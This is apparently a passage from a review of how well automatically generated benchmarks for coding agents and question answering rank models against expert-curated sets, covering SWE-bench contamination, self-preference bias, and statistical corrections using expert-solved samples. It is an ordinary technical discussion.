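The models' scores are also too close together for a correlation to be very informative. Six of the eight models scored between 63.5% and 69.4% on Terminal-Bench, and six scored between 50% and 57.5% on TerminalWorld. With 200 tasks, each TerminalWorld score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Adding one weak model that solved 10% of the tasks in each set would have raised the correlation from 0.20 to 0.93. Neither correlation by itself shows whether the two sets test the same abilities.

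TerminalWorld and Terminal-Bench cover different subjects. TerminalWorld includes many tasks on managing containers and cloud services, which are rare in Terminal-Bench, and 91% of the distinct commands in TerminalWorld's reference solutions appear in no Terminal-Bench solution. Differences in subject could change how agents rank even if experts had written both sets.

*SWE-Bench++* reports model rankings that differ by programming language, even though a single pipeline built all the tasks. Wang and colleagues ran nine models in SWE-agent on 1,782 of its tasks and counted a task as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeded. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first overall with 36.2%, followed by GPT-5 with 34.6%. On the Python tasks, GPT-5 led with 43.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 tied for fifth with 34.3%. On the C and C++ tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 led with 57.3%, and GPT-5 was fourth with 30.8%.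 The Spearman correlation between the Python ranking and the C and C++ ranking is about 0.6. SWE-bench contains only Python tasks, so a difference between its model ranking and that of SWE-Bench++ could come from the mix of languages alone.

Chu and colleagues also offer evidence from the agents' logs. In 55.3% of failed attempts, the agent never used a specialised tool that appears in the reference solution. One agent that had to produce a file in DjVu, a format for scanned documents, spent 56 turns building it byte by byte and never tried the DjVu programs already installed. That example supports their reading, but the percentage is weaker evidence because successful agents also tended to use different commands from the reference solution. The percentage would be more informative alongside the same figure for successful attempts.

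Their explanation may still be right. Testing it would require running the same models, including some much weaker ones, on both sets with the same scaffold and settings. If random halves of each set agreed well but the two sets still disagreed, the sets would be measuring different things. Chu and colleagues considered it infeasible to rerun every model on Terminal-Bench. Their comparison covers only the 200 tasks that people had reviewed, so it provides little evidence about the other 1,330.

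### Whether the reference set deserves to be the standard

A low correlation counts against a generated set only if the reference set ranks systems well. In materials science, the reference set, MatTools, hardly ranks them. The ten models scored between 92.7% and 97.7% on it, and with 100 questions a score near 96% has a standard error of about 2 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 93.7% on MatTools but 21.3% and 29.3% on the generated sets, while Claude Opus 5 scored at least 90% on all three. These two models clearly differ in ability, and the generated sets separate them, while MatTools puts them four points apart. The correlations of 0.59 and 0.38 between MatTools and the generated sets therefore reflect the weakness of MatTools more than any weakness in the new tasks.

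MatTools is also a doubtful example of expert curation. Kim and colleagues call it human-curated, but they also say that many of its tasks derive from the code and documentation of one software library. CompBioBench is a better reference, but four of the ten models already scored above 90% on it, so it may not remain one for long.

Models may have seen the bugs and fixes in SWE-bench Verified during training, because its 500 vetted tasks come from well-known public repositories. OpenAI, which released the set in 2024, has since published an analysis of why it no longer reliably measures the coding ability of the strongest models. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) followed up by testing how much four recent models remember.

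Each model first received a task's identifier and a small part of the bug report, without any code, and then the rest of the report piece by piece. Human experts compared the replies with the real fix and looked for details that the model had not yet been told. For every model, they found such details in more than 65% of the tasks, and in more than 18% the model recalled parts of the actual fix or its tests. The first figure may overstate how often the models had seen the bug before, because it includes cases where the model named only the right file or function, which a model that knows the project well could do without having seen the bug. Knowing the project well is less likely to explain the second figure.

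Chen and colleagues then disguised the repositories by rewording the bug reports, renaming files and functions, reordering definitions and rewriting the code around the bug without changing what it did. A class called QuerySet, for instance, might become LedgerSuite. For the code changes, they ran the tests to confirm that the bug was still there and that everything else still worked. The share of tasks the models solved was 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points lower in the disguised repositories, and renaming lowered it the most.

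Much of the loss on SWE-bench Verified seems to have come from removing familiar names and code, rather than from the disguise making the tasks harder. When the same disguise was applied to tasks from SWE-rebench, a continually updated benchmark of the same kind, using only issues newer than the models, the models needed more steps but solved about as many tasks as they did without it.

The loss differed by 8.4 points between the most and least affected models, which matters for rankings. If familiarity explains that difference, two models a few points apart on SWE-bench Verified could be in the wrong order because one has memorized more of the repositories. A newly generated set that reversed their order might rank them more accurately.

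Builders of automatically generated sets can keep adding recent tasks, but models may still have seen the older tasks in training. Vergopoulos and colleagues compared results on SWA-Bench tasks from before and after each model's training data ended. GPT-4o solved 12.2% of the older tasks and 7.2% of the newer ones. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 3% of the time, but they ran six such tests, and the probability of at least one result this unlikely arising by chance is about 15%. On SWEE-Bench, which uses less popular repositories, GPT-4o did equally well on old and new tasks. They could not run the same check on SWE-bench because all of its tasks in their comparison were too old.

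If GPT-4o had memorized some of the older code, that could explain why it led Claude 3.5 Haiku on SWE-bench but not on SWA-Bench. The one reversal in ranking between SetUpAgent's sets and their reference set would then be due to a problem with the reference set. The three-task difference on SWA-Bench is too small to settle this.

Chen and colleagues note that continually updated task sets are small and cover fewer types of issue. Restricting a set to tasks newer than the latest model also shrinks it, which makes its ranking less precise. If each model is tested only on tasks newer than its own training data, as Wang and colleagues propose for SWE-Bench++, models with different training dates attempt different tasks, so a fair comparison must use only the tasks that are new to all of them.

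Expert tasks with unpublished answers avoid this trade-off for a while. Nearly half of Q-DevBench's expert tasks use data that had never been public. But Cai and colleagues plan to release every prompt, rubric, data file and reference answer, and models trained after that may have seen them.

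## What comparisons of question-answering benchmarks have found

Studies of question-answering benchmarks can include more models than studies of agents, and thousands of questions, because a model can answer a multiple-choice question in seconds. An agent may need an hour and its own virtual machine per task. Question-answering studies can also match generated questions closely to human-written ones, for example by having a language model write new questions about paragraphs that people have already written questions about. But most of the human-written questions come from exams, crowd workers or ordinary users, so they are usually less carefully checked than SUPER's Expert set.

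### How averaging raises agreement

*YourBench* (2025) presents a tool that turns documents into test questions. The tool used a few Wikipedia pages per subject to produce new versions of seven subjects in MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions, for less than $15 in total. Eight models took both versions, and their average scores across the seven subjects put them in the same order, a Spearman correlation of 1.00. But the correlation was only 0.30 across the 56 separate scores, one for each model in each subject.

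The published scores for four of the subjects show why the two figures differ:

| Subject | Average score, original | Average score, generated | Spearman correlation between the models' rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social science | 83% | 48% | 0.88 |
| World religions | 81% | 53% | 0.93 |
| Astronomy | 75% | 67% | 0.81 |
| Virology | 51% | 58% | 0.92 |

The models stayed in roughly the same order within each subject, but the order of the subjects by difficulty changed. Social science was the easiest of the four in MMLU and the hardest in the generated version. Qwen2.5 72B, one of the strongest models, scored 91% on the original social science questions, while the much weaker Qwen1 7B scored 44% in virology. On the generated questions, Qwen2.5 72B scored 52% in social science and Qwen1 7B scored 55% in virology. This counts as a reversal in the correlation over 56 data points, although Qwen2.5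 72B still beat Qwen1 7B in both subjects.

Suppose the score of model $i$ in subject $j$ is $a_i+b_j+e_{ij}$, where $a_i$ is the model's general ability, $b_j$ is how easy the subject's questions are, and $e_{ij}$ is everything else. The model's average over all subjects is then

$$a_i+\bar b+\bar e_i$$

$\bar b$ is the same for every model, so it can't affect their order, and $\bar e_i$ is small because errors in different subjects partly cancel out. The 56 separate scores still contain $b_j$, the term the new questions changed most.

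The correlation of 1.00 is relevant to someone choosing the best all-round model, while someone choosing a model for virology needs the correlation within that subject. The low correlation of 0.30 is a reason not to use the generated questions to decide whether a model knows more virology than social science. Since the tool is meant for people who want a test in their own field, the correlations within single subjects are the best guide to what most of them can expect.

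Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, report a similar pair of figures. They took paragraphs from twelve human-made question-answering datasets, had thirteen models write new questions about them, and tested models on both the human and the generated questions. When they pooled questions from five of the question-writing models, the tested models' average scores across all datasets on the human and generated questions had a Spearman correlation of 0.91. Their scores on individual datasets had a Pearson correlation of 0.74. The different coefficients may explain some of the gap, but averaging also raises the first figure.

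### How far apart the models are

Two of the eight models in *YourBench*'s comparison, Llama 2 7B and Qwen1 7B, took the bottom two places in all four subjects on both versions. Leaving them out lowers the correlation in astronomy from 0.81 to 0.53. In the other three subjects, it falls to between 0.71 and 0.83. The other six models scored between 48.6% and 52.1% on the generated social science questions. Each score has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the order of those six models on these questions is largely due to chance.

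The highest agreement in a larger sample comes from *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2026). Its question generator, BenchMaker, produced substitutes for three human-made benchmarks: MATH (mathematics), MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and HellaSwag (common sense). Over 21 models, the Pearson correlations with the originals were 0.931, 0.969 and 0.946, and the Spearman correlation averaged 0.967. But the models ranged from small, old ones such as phi-2 and Vicuna 7B to DeepSeek-V3, and most reasonable sets of questions would rank such different models correctly. Asking GPT-4o mini for questions without BenchMaker's refinements already gave Pearson correlations of 0.65 to 0.87.

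Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, compared models that were closer together. They used GPT-4 Turbo to recreate parts of two reading-comprehension datasets, CondaQA and DROP. CondaQA tests whether a model understands negation. It asks the same question about four versions of a passage, for instance with the negation reworded or removed, and a model is fully consistent only if it answers correctly for all four. DROP asks questions that require counting, sorting or arithmetic. These are the percentages of fully consistent answers on CondaQA and the F1 scores on DROP, which measure the overlap in words with the correct answer:

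| Model | CondaQA, original | CondaQA, generated | DROP, original | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 51.2 | 36.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| o3-mini | 41.9 | 52.3 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 39.5 | 45.5 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 39.5 | 38.6 | 57.9 | 75.8 |
| GPT-4o | 37.2 | 47.7 | 61.7 | 84.8 |

On DROP, every model scored 17 to 24 points higher on the generated questions, and the models ranked in the same order. On CondaQA, Llama 3.3 fell from first to last, and tau-b between the two rankings was −0.32. Gill and colleagues conclude that generated sets can't yet reliably replace human-written ones, even for comparing models.

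The CondaQA results are weak evidence for that conclusion. The percentages imply that each set had only about 44 groups of four passages, so each score has a standard error of about 7.5 points. On the original set, the four models that scored below Llama 3.3 were within two groups of each other. A second human-written set of that size could easily have ranked them differently, so close agreement was unlikely for any new set. On DROP, the models were 24 points apart, and the ranking held despite a large change in difficulty.

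The study gives stronger evidence that generated questions can pass expert review and still be much easier than the ones they replace. GPT-4 Turbo did poorly when given the instructions written for crowd workers. After the team had revised the prompts and filters many times, one of the researchers judged 73% of the model's CondaQA questions and 89% of its DROP questions valid. Sixteen language-processing researchers then compared generated and original items without knowing which were which. They judged 65% of the generated CondaQA questions valid and 58% of the original ones. Yet even after Gill and colleagues removed invalid and ambiguous items, most models scored higher on the generated versions. Gill and colleagues suspect that the generated items follow the guidelines more closely but are simpler and less inventive.

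*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) reports a similar result with newer models. It tests how well models grade mathematical proofs, using a set of expert-graded proofs and a synthetic set. Models' scores on the two sets had a Pearson correlation of 0.89. Most models did better on the synthetic set, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Thinking did clearly worse on it. The error for one model can therefore be large even when the overall correlation is high, which is a problem for anyone deciding whether to use that model.

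### Which model writes the questions

Majurski and Matuszek also measured agreement separately for each of the thirteen models that wrote questions. For multiple-choice questions, the Spearman correlation with the human ranking was 0.92 when Llama-4-Maverick wrote them, 0.75 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.25 for Llama-3.2-3B. Small models such as Llama-3.2-3B made more mistakes in the answers to the questions they wrote. GPT-4.1-mini's questions contained so much detail that nearly every model got nearly all of them right, leaving little difference in scores to rank the models by.

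With only thirteen models to rank, the 95% intervals for 0.92 (about 0.75 to 0.98) and 0.75 (about 0.33 to 0.92) overlap. The difference between those two writers may therefore be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 0.92 and 0.25. Many of the human questions made no sense without their paragraph, so Majurski and Matuszek had a model reword them and add wrong answer options. Llama-4-Maverick did this for the main results, which may have given it an advantage. They report much the same results when two other models did the rewording.

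Models that wrote good multiple-choice questions did not always write good open-ended ones, which the tested model answers in its own words. The correlation for the mixture of five writers fell from 0.91 on multiple-choice questions to 0.61 on open-ended ones, where the best single writer, Gemma 3 27B, reached 0.85. These rankings clearly depend on the format, although the paper says its findings don't. Builders should therefore test a generator in the format they plan to use. If they can't, the mixture is a reasonable choice for multiple-choice questions, where it did almost as well as the best writer.

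The instructions and checks around the generator matter too. Yuan and colleagues propose ten criteria for judging a benchmark generator, in four groups:

- **Validity:** whether the answers are correct and the questions test the requested ability.
- **Diversity:** how much the questions vary in wording, in meaning, and in which models get them right.
- **Difficulty:** whether difficulty labels match the models' actual error rates, and how hard the hardest questions are.
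- **The benchmark as a whole:** how well scores correlate with those on a human-made set, whether rewording the request changes the results, and what each question costs in time and money.

They then added improvements to a plain prompt one at a time and measured the effect on mathematics questions. The correctness scores come from a language model, with the human-made set fixed at 1:

| Version | Correctness of answers | Pearson correlation with MATH |
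|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.69 | 0.654 |
| Adding more varied questions | 0.66 | 0.780 |
| Adding a check after each step of writing | 0.93 | 0.792 |
| Adding a comparison with the generator's own later attempts | 0.99 | 0.851 |
| Adding hard questions as examples for new ones | 0.97 | 0.895 |
| Adding strategies for making questions harder | 0.92 | 0.931 |

For the comparison with later attempts, the generator solves its own question several times. If the most common result differs from its original answer, it compares the reasoning behind both and picks one. The share of attempts that disagree with the final answer is the question's difficulty label, which guides the last two steps. This carries the same risk as AutoSciBench's search for tasks that its solver fails, because a question also looks hard when its final answer is wrong. Correctness fell from 0.99 to 0.92 in the last two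 steps, but the correlation with MATH rose, so at this level of error the harder questions helped the ranking more than the extra mistakes hurt it.

Yuan and colleagues checked 80 finished questions by hand and found six faulty, or 7.5%. They argue that such faults don't affect the significance of a ranking. Let $K$ be the share of faulty questions and $p$ the chance that a model's answer matches the listed one on them. A model with true accuracy $\theta$ on the sound questions then has an expected score of

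$$\pi=(1-K)\,\theta+K\,p$$

If $p$ is the same for two models, the one with the higher $\theta$ still scores higher. An execution check has to meet the same condition and can fail in the same way. A model related to the generator may make the same mistakes and so match more of the wrong answers. If $p$ is 60% for that model and 20% for another, faults in 7.5% of the questions give the related model an undeserved 3 points. Even when $p$ is equal, the gap between the models is multiplied by $1-K$, so detecting it takes more questions.

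### Generated prompts with a model as judge

Many uses of language models have no single correct answer. For such tasks, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-shot Benchmarking*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 500 prompts for each kind of task and then grade every system's response on a six-point scale. For chat and questions about images, they compared the resulting rankings with those from LMArena's crowd votes. For translation, they used rankings from professional translators in WMT24, an annual competition.

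| Task | Systems | Pairs ranked as people ranked them | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat in English | 22 | 86% | 0.71 |
| Chat in Chinese | 22 | 84% | 0.67 |
| Chat in French | 12 | 85% | 0.70 |
| Chat in Korean | 13 | 85% | 0.69 |
| Questions about images | 12 | 85% | 0.70 |
| Translation, 11 language pairs | up to 7 | 79% | 0.58 |

For chat, the study also had the same judge grade responses to real users' prompts from LMArena. In English, 90% of the 231 pairs then matched the human ranking, 11 more pairs than with generated prompts. The judge can't explain the difference because it graded both sets. The real prompts had an advantage, since they came from the same site as the human ranking. In French, the generated prompts matched the human ranking on one more pair out of 66 than the real prompts did.

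The generated English prompts cost about $5. Their ranking of models matched the crowd's more closely than a ranking by average score on a group of standard benchmarks did (83%), but slightly less closely than a ranking by average rank on the same benchmarks (89%). Where human-made tests existed, they could therefore match the crowd's ranking about as well as the generated prompts did.

The choice of judge made a large difference. With Claude's English prompts, replacing Claude as judge with Qwen2.5 7B lowered the share of correctly ordered pairs from 85% to 70%. With Claude as judge and prompts from other models, the share was 75% to 81%. Qwen models often judged better when a Qwen model had written the prompts. Pombal and colleagues suggest this may be because the Qwen judges then gave their verdicts in the required format more often.

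Making the generated items more varied helped more than adding items. The generator's prompt specified a topic, difficulty, style, length and type of user for each item, and using more of these specifications raised the share of correctly ordered pairs by over 6 points. Going from 100 to 500 items raised it by only 2.5 points. BenchMaker gained more from size. Its correlation with MMLU-Pro rose from 0.898 to 0.969 as the number of questions per subject grew from 125 to 500. In both studies, each additional question helped less than the ones before it.

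### When the questions favour the model that wrote them

The same generated questions can rank one part of a system correctly and another part wrongly. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) tested retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program finds relevant passages and a language model writes an answer from them. The study used four document collections, two of them internal to the software company Pega. Each collection had about 100 questions written by humans and 100 by GPT-4o.

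In the first experiment, GPT-4o mini wrote every answer and only the retrieval settings changed. The search program gave it one passage, up to five, up to ten, or always ten, even if some were barely relevant. The four settings ranked similarly on the human and generated questions. Tau averaged 0.84 over the four collections when answers were scored with BLEU, a measure of shared wording, and 0.67 with ROUGE.

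The rankings did not agree on one measure, Context Precision, which had an average tau of 0.08. It rates whether the most useful passages come first in the search results. GPT-4o wrote each question from a single document, and the top search result was often enough to answer it. Real users' questions often took several passages to answer, so settings that returned only one did worse.

In the second experiment, the retrieval settings stayed fixed and five models took turns writing the answers: GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. The human and generated questions now often ranked them differently, and tau was sometimes negative. Van Elburg and colleagues offer two possible explanations:

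- **Task mismatch:** The generated questions are more specific than the human ones. A person asks how many state parks there are in Virginia, a question whose answer depends on the year, while GPT-4o asks which award a particular actor won at a particular festival. Models may differ more in how they handle vague questions than precise ones.
- **Style:** GPT-4o also wrote the reference answers, so measures of shared wording may reward models that phrase things as GPT-4o does.

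The study didn't test either explanation. Style in the reference answers can't account for all of the disagreement, because two measures that don't use reference answers also showed disagreement. The human answers in the two Pega collections also had some of a model's style, because people had produced them by editing answers from the company's own AI assistants.

The results of the two experiments may also differ partly because the four retrieval settings were easier to rank than the five models. Retrieving more text usually improved the answers, so almost any set of questions would rank the settings in the same order. The models had no such natural order, and with about 100 questions per set and no significance tests, some of the disagreement over their ranking could be noise.

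Other studies test more directly whether generated questions favour the model that wrote them. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) had models create translation tests and judge the results. For translation into English, models nearly always ranked themselves higher than the other models' tests ranked them, sometimes enough to change the order. The bias was smaller, but still present, when an independent program scored the translations, so it comes from both the test texts and the judging. *Silencer* (2025) also finds that models do better on questions they wrote, in mathematics and language understanding, and attributes this to several causes. AutoSciBench penalised the models that generated its tasks, but only because it kept revising tasks until those models failed them.

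Such a bias might also explain Llama 3.3's fall on CondaQA. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the generated version, and all three OpenAI models scored 6 to 11 points higher on it, while Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5 scored lower. But GPT-4 Turbo also wrote the generated version of DROP, and Llama 3.3 gained more on that than any OpenAI model did.

### Which results apply to tasks scored by execution

The studies differ in what they gave the generator to work from as well as in how many systems they ranked:

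| Comparison | Systems | Basis of the generated questions | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *YourBench*, average over seven subjects | 8 | Wikipedia pages on each subject | Spearman 1.00 |
| Majurski and Matuszek, average over twelve datasets | 13 | The same paragraphs as the human questions | Spearman 0.91 |
| Gill and colleagues, DROP | 5 | The same passages | Tau 1.00 |
| Gill and colleagues, CondaQA | 5 | The same passages | Tau-b −0.32 |
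| Van Elburg and colleagues, retrieval settings | 4 | The same document collections | Average tau 0.84 with BLEU |
| Van Elburg and colleagues, answering models | 5 | The same document collections | Inconsistent, sometimes negative |
| Pombal and colleagues, English chat | 22 | Lists of topics and styles | Tau 0.71 |
| Yuan and colleagues, average of three fields | 21 | Descriptions of each subject | Spearman 0.967 |

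Generated benchmarks don't need source documents to rank models as expert-curated ones do, since BenchMaker did very well without any. Documents are more useful for getting answers right, especially on recent or private subjects that the generator knows little about. *YourBench* uses a program to check that quoted passages appear in the document, but about 15% of its questions still failed human review. When Majurski and Matuszek used textbooks to recreate part of MMLU-Pro, the new rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.83 with the original ones, and nine of the 120 questions they checked were faulty.

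Documents can't be used this way for SUPER's Auto tasks, because a README doesn't contain the result of an experiment that nobody has run, whereas a textbook usually contains the answer to a question about it. The README can show only that the task is plausible. But running code reveals some faults that reading can't, such as a missing dataset.

The generator's style should matter less for execution checks, because Script-Executed never compares an agent's wording with a reference answer. But the generator still chooses the repositories and writes the instructions, so models that interpret instructions as it does may have an advantage. When a model also writes the tests, as in SessionFarmer, related models may share its assumptions about file names or formats. Using generators from several companies would reduce both risks. Researchers could measure these risks by having two models write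 tasks for the same repositories and checking whether models related to each generator do better on its tasks.

The effects of averaging and the spread of ability apply to any kind of task. A score on the Auto set is an average over hundreds of repositories, so differences in difficulty between repositories largely cancel out. This helps the overall ranking, but it could hide a generated set's failure to rank agents correctly on one kind of work, such as adapting data loaders. Researchers can check for this by computing agreement separately for each kind of problem, as the MMLU subjects allow, if each kind has enough tasks.

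The finding that about 100 items are enough is the least likely to transfer to agent tasks. Pombal and colleagues graded every response on a six-point scale and compared systems of widely varying strength. An execution check gives only a pass or a fail, and in 2024 more than 80% of attempts at the Auto tasks failed, so each task gave less information about which of two agents was better.

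## Combining many cheaply scored tasks with a few that experts have solved

Having experts solve all 604 of SUPER's Auto tasks would cost nearly $90,000. A cheaper option is to have them solve a random sample, measure the execution check's error on that sample, and use it to correct the score on the full set. This works even if the check is inaccurate, but the result may then be no more precise than a score from the expert-solved sample alone.

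### Correcting the check with a random sample

Suppose an agent attempts $N$ generated tasks, and let $c_i$ be 1 if the execution check passes attempt $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. Experts solve a random sample $S$ of $n$ of these tasks, which gives each sampled attempt a gold score $g_i$, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The estimate of the agent's true success rate is then

$$\hat p=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}c_i+\frac1n\sum_{i\in S}(g_i-c_i)$$

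This is called prediction-powered inference, because the cheap score serves as a prediction of the expensive one.

In an invented example, the check passes 120 of an agent's 600 attempts, or 20%. Experts solve 50 of the tasks. On those 50, the check passes 11 attempts (22%) and the agent is right on 7 (14%). The check therefore overstates the agent's success rate by 8 points on the sample, and the estimate for the full set is 20 − 8 = 12%. This is lower than the 14% from the gold scores alone because the check passed a slightly larger share of attempts in the sample than in the full set, which suggests that the sample was a little easy for this agent.

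The estimate is right on average however bad the check is. Its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(g)}{N}+\left(\frac1n-\frac1N\right)\mathrm{Var}(g-c)$$

The first term is the uncertainty that would remain if experts solved all $N$ tasks. The second is the uncertainty added when they solve only $n$ of them, and it is small when the check and the gold score usually agree.

### The sample must come from the same tasks

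SUPER's 45 expert-solved tasks can't serve as the sample because they weren't drawn at random from the Auto tasks. A correction based on the Masked set, which comes from the same 45 solutions, could produce an impossible success rate. On that set, the Script-Executed check agreed with accuracy in 69% of cases. If all the disagreements were failed attempts that the check passed, the check scored the agent 31 points too high. Subtracting 31 points from the same agent's 18.8% on the Auto set gives a success rate of −12%.

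Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a different correction, partly because prediction-powered estimates become biased when the two sets of tasks differ. They estimate $s$, the share of successes that the check passes, and $f$, the share of failures that it passes, and then solve the earlier formula for the observed rate $q$ backwards:

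$$\hat p=\frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

This allows the two sets to differ in difficulty, as long as $s$ and $f$ are the same on both. On SUPER they clearly aren't, because the Masked values of $s=1$ and $f=0.53$ turn the Auto score of 18.8% into −73%. With either method, experts still have to solve some of the Auto tasks.

Experts can also easily bias a random sample by dropping tasks from it. About 19% of the Auto tasks are probably impossible, and experts will want to skip any they draw. These should stay in the sample and count as failures for every agent, because the other 554 tasks also include impossible ones, and the check may pass some attempts at them. A task that an expert ran out of time on is harder to deal with, because dropping it makes the sample easier than the full set.

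The Auto tasks are also missing settings. If researchers add them only to the sampled tasks, agents will get different instructions on those tasks than on the rest. Researchers should add the settings to every task, perhaps with a language model's help, before they draw the sample and run the agents.

### How much the correction gains

On the Masked set, ReAct-SUPER with GPT-4o had an accuracy of 41.6%. If each score is a pass or a fail, the variance of a single gold score is 0.416 × 0.584 = 0.24. If $g$ and $c$ can each be only 0 or 1, they differ by 1 whenever they disagree, so $\mathrm{Var}(g-c)$ is the share of tasks on which they disagree minus the square of the average difference.

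If a check agrees with the gold score 90% of the time, as Script-Executed does with landmarks, the difference between the two scores has a variance of at most 0.10. An expert-solved task is then worth more than two tasks scored by gold answers alone. At 69% agreement, the rate Script-Executed reached with accuracy, the variance ranges from 0.21, if the check's errors are all false passes, to 0.31, if false passes and false failures are equally common. The correction then helps little, and may even be worse than ignoring the check.

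Giving the check less weight solves this. Replacing $c_i$ with $\lambda c_i$ throughout the estimator keeps it right on average for any fixed $\lambda$, and the best value is

$$\lambda^*=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(g,c)}{\mathrm{Var}(c)}$$

With this weight, $n$ expert-solved tasks are worth $n/\big(1-\rho^2(1-n/N)\big)$ tasks scored by gold answers alone, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the check and the gold score. A useless check has a correlation of zero and gets a weight of zero. For 50 expert-solved tasks out of 604, the results are:

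| Agreement with gold scores | The check's errors | Worth at full weight | Best weight | Worth at best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | All false passes | 118 tasks | 0.81 | 129 tasks |
| 90% | Half false passes, half false failures | 109 tasks | 0.79 | 119 tasks |
| 69% | All false passes | 56 tasks | 0.57 | 66 tasks |
| 69% | Half false passes, half false failures | 40 tasks | 0.36 | 57 tasks |

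At SUPER's cost of $146 per expert-solved task, the 90% check would save at least $8,600. In the third row, which is probably closest to Script-Executed's real performance on the Masked set, the saving is about $2,300. Script-Executed could make errors less often on the Auto tasks, but nobody has measured its error rate there.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives rules of thumb from simulations with language models as judges. Combining a judge with human labels is worthwhile if $\rho^2$ is at least 0.4, and a judge with $\rho^2$ below 0.2 is too poor to use. In this example, a check with 90% agreement has a $\rho^2$ of 0.63 to 0.67, while one with 69% agreement has 0.12 to 0.27. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 expert labels because the correction becomes unreliable with very few.

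### Tests on images, proteins and chat

The method has worked moderately well on real data. In *AutoEval Done Right*, Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024) took three collections that already had a full set of trusted labels, hid most of the labels, and tried to recover the models' true scores from the rest.

For five image classifiers on ImageNet, the automatic score was each classifier's confidence in its own answers. The correction increased the effective number of trusted labels by about 50%. The gain was about the same for seven models that predict how mutations affect a protein, where the trusted labels were laboratory measurements and the automatic ones came from another prediction model. In the protein test, only the version that adjusted the weight of the automatic scores improved on the laboratory data alone. The version that gave them full weight did worse, as in the last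 row of the table above.

The third test used 16,000 LMArena votes on answers from 20 language models, with a language model as the cheap judge. The gain was 20% to 35%, depending on which model judged. In all three tests, the adjusted version also ranked the models more accurately than the trusted labels alone. These are useful savings, but an evaluation that needed 100 expert labels would still need 65 or more.

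### A limit when the agent is better than the judge

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that such modest gains are to be expected when a judge assesses a model that is better than itself. No unbiased method can then make expert labels worth more than twice as much, however many cheap scores it uses. The proof assumes that:

- both scores are pass or fail;
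- the expert labels are a random sample;
- the judge agrees with the true score at least half the time, but no more often than the model being tested succeeds.

Under the last assumption, the judge is no more accurate at scoring answers than the model is at the task, which limits the gain. If the model succeeds 90% of the time, the judge is wrong on at least 10% of the answers. It therefore makes at least as many mistakes as the model, and its verdicts don't reliably identify the model's few failures.

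On MMLU, Dorner and colleagues found gains below a factor of two except when the strongest models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as judge, they were always below two. The gains rose when the judge gave a probability instead of a verdict, and they slightly exceeded two for one model that was 5% less accurate than the judge.

The limit doesn't apply to SUPER's 2024 results, because the check agreed with the accuracy score in 69% of cases while the agent succeeded in only 42%. Checking that a script ran is also much easier than getting it to run. But the limit can apply to stronger agents, when the check wrongly fails at least as many good attempts as it rightly fails bad ones. For example, if an agent solves 90 of 100 tasks, and the check wrongly fails 9 of those and catches 8 of the 10 real failures, it agrees with the gold scores 89% of the time. Yet adding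 its scores improves precision only as much as having at most 1.45 times as many expert solutions would. Wrongly failing good attempts hardly mattered when agents failed most tasks, but it becomes the main problem as agents improve.

A high agreement rate therefore doesn't show that a check is useful. A check that passed 90% of the same agent's attempts at random would still have an agreement rate of 82%. High agreement also doesn't guarantee correct rankings. Dorner and colleagues show that if the agreement rate is $r$ for every model, uncorrected scores are certain to rank two models correctly only when the models' true scores differ by more than $2(1-r)$. That is 20 points at 90% agreement and 62 points at 69%.

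### Correcting each agent separately

Comparing agents requires a separate correction for each one, because the check may be more lenient with some than with others. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used language models to judge two other models' answers to biology questions. For one judge, the difference $s-f$ was 0.53 on one model's answers and 0.18 on the other's. Estimating $s$ and $f$ on one model's answers and applying them to both models could lead researchers to conclude confidently that the worse model was better.

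Correcting each agent's score separately takes a lot of work when people have to grade every model's answers. It takes much less when tasks have gold answers, because once an expert has solved a task, that solution can be used to score every agent that attempts it. Fifty expert solutions are enough whether there are two agents to correct or twenty.

In the earlier example of two agents with different kinds of failure, agent A truly solved 40% of tasks and agent B 35%, but the check gave them 39% and 44.5%. With 50 expert-solved tasks out of 604, the corrected estimates would put A 5 points ahead on average. But if the agents' results are independent, the difference has a standard error of 7 points, compared with 10 for the gold scores alone. The correction therefore removes B's false lead but doesn't prove that A is better. Even if experts solved all 604 tasks, the standard error would be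 2.8 points, so a 5-point lead still wouldn't be statistically significant by the usual standard.

### Which tasks experts should solve

With a purely random sample, experts spend much of their time on tasks where the script never started, and the check is nearly always right on those tasks. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) develops rules for deciding when an expensive rating is worth buying. The estimate stays unbiased if every item has a known chance of selection and items less likely to be selected get more weight.

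In the example with 600 tasks, suppose 72 of the 120 attempts that passed the check are real successes. With a random sample of 50 tasks, the standard error is 3.9 points. If the check never fails a good attempt, experts can ignore the 480 tasks where the attempt failed and solve 50 of the other 120, which reduces the standard error to 1.7 points. With several agents, experts can concentrate on the tasks where the check passed at least one agent's attempt.

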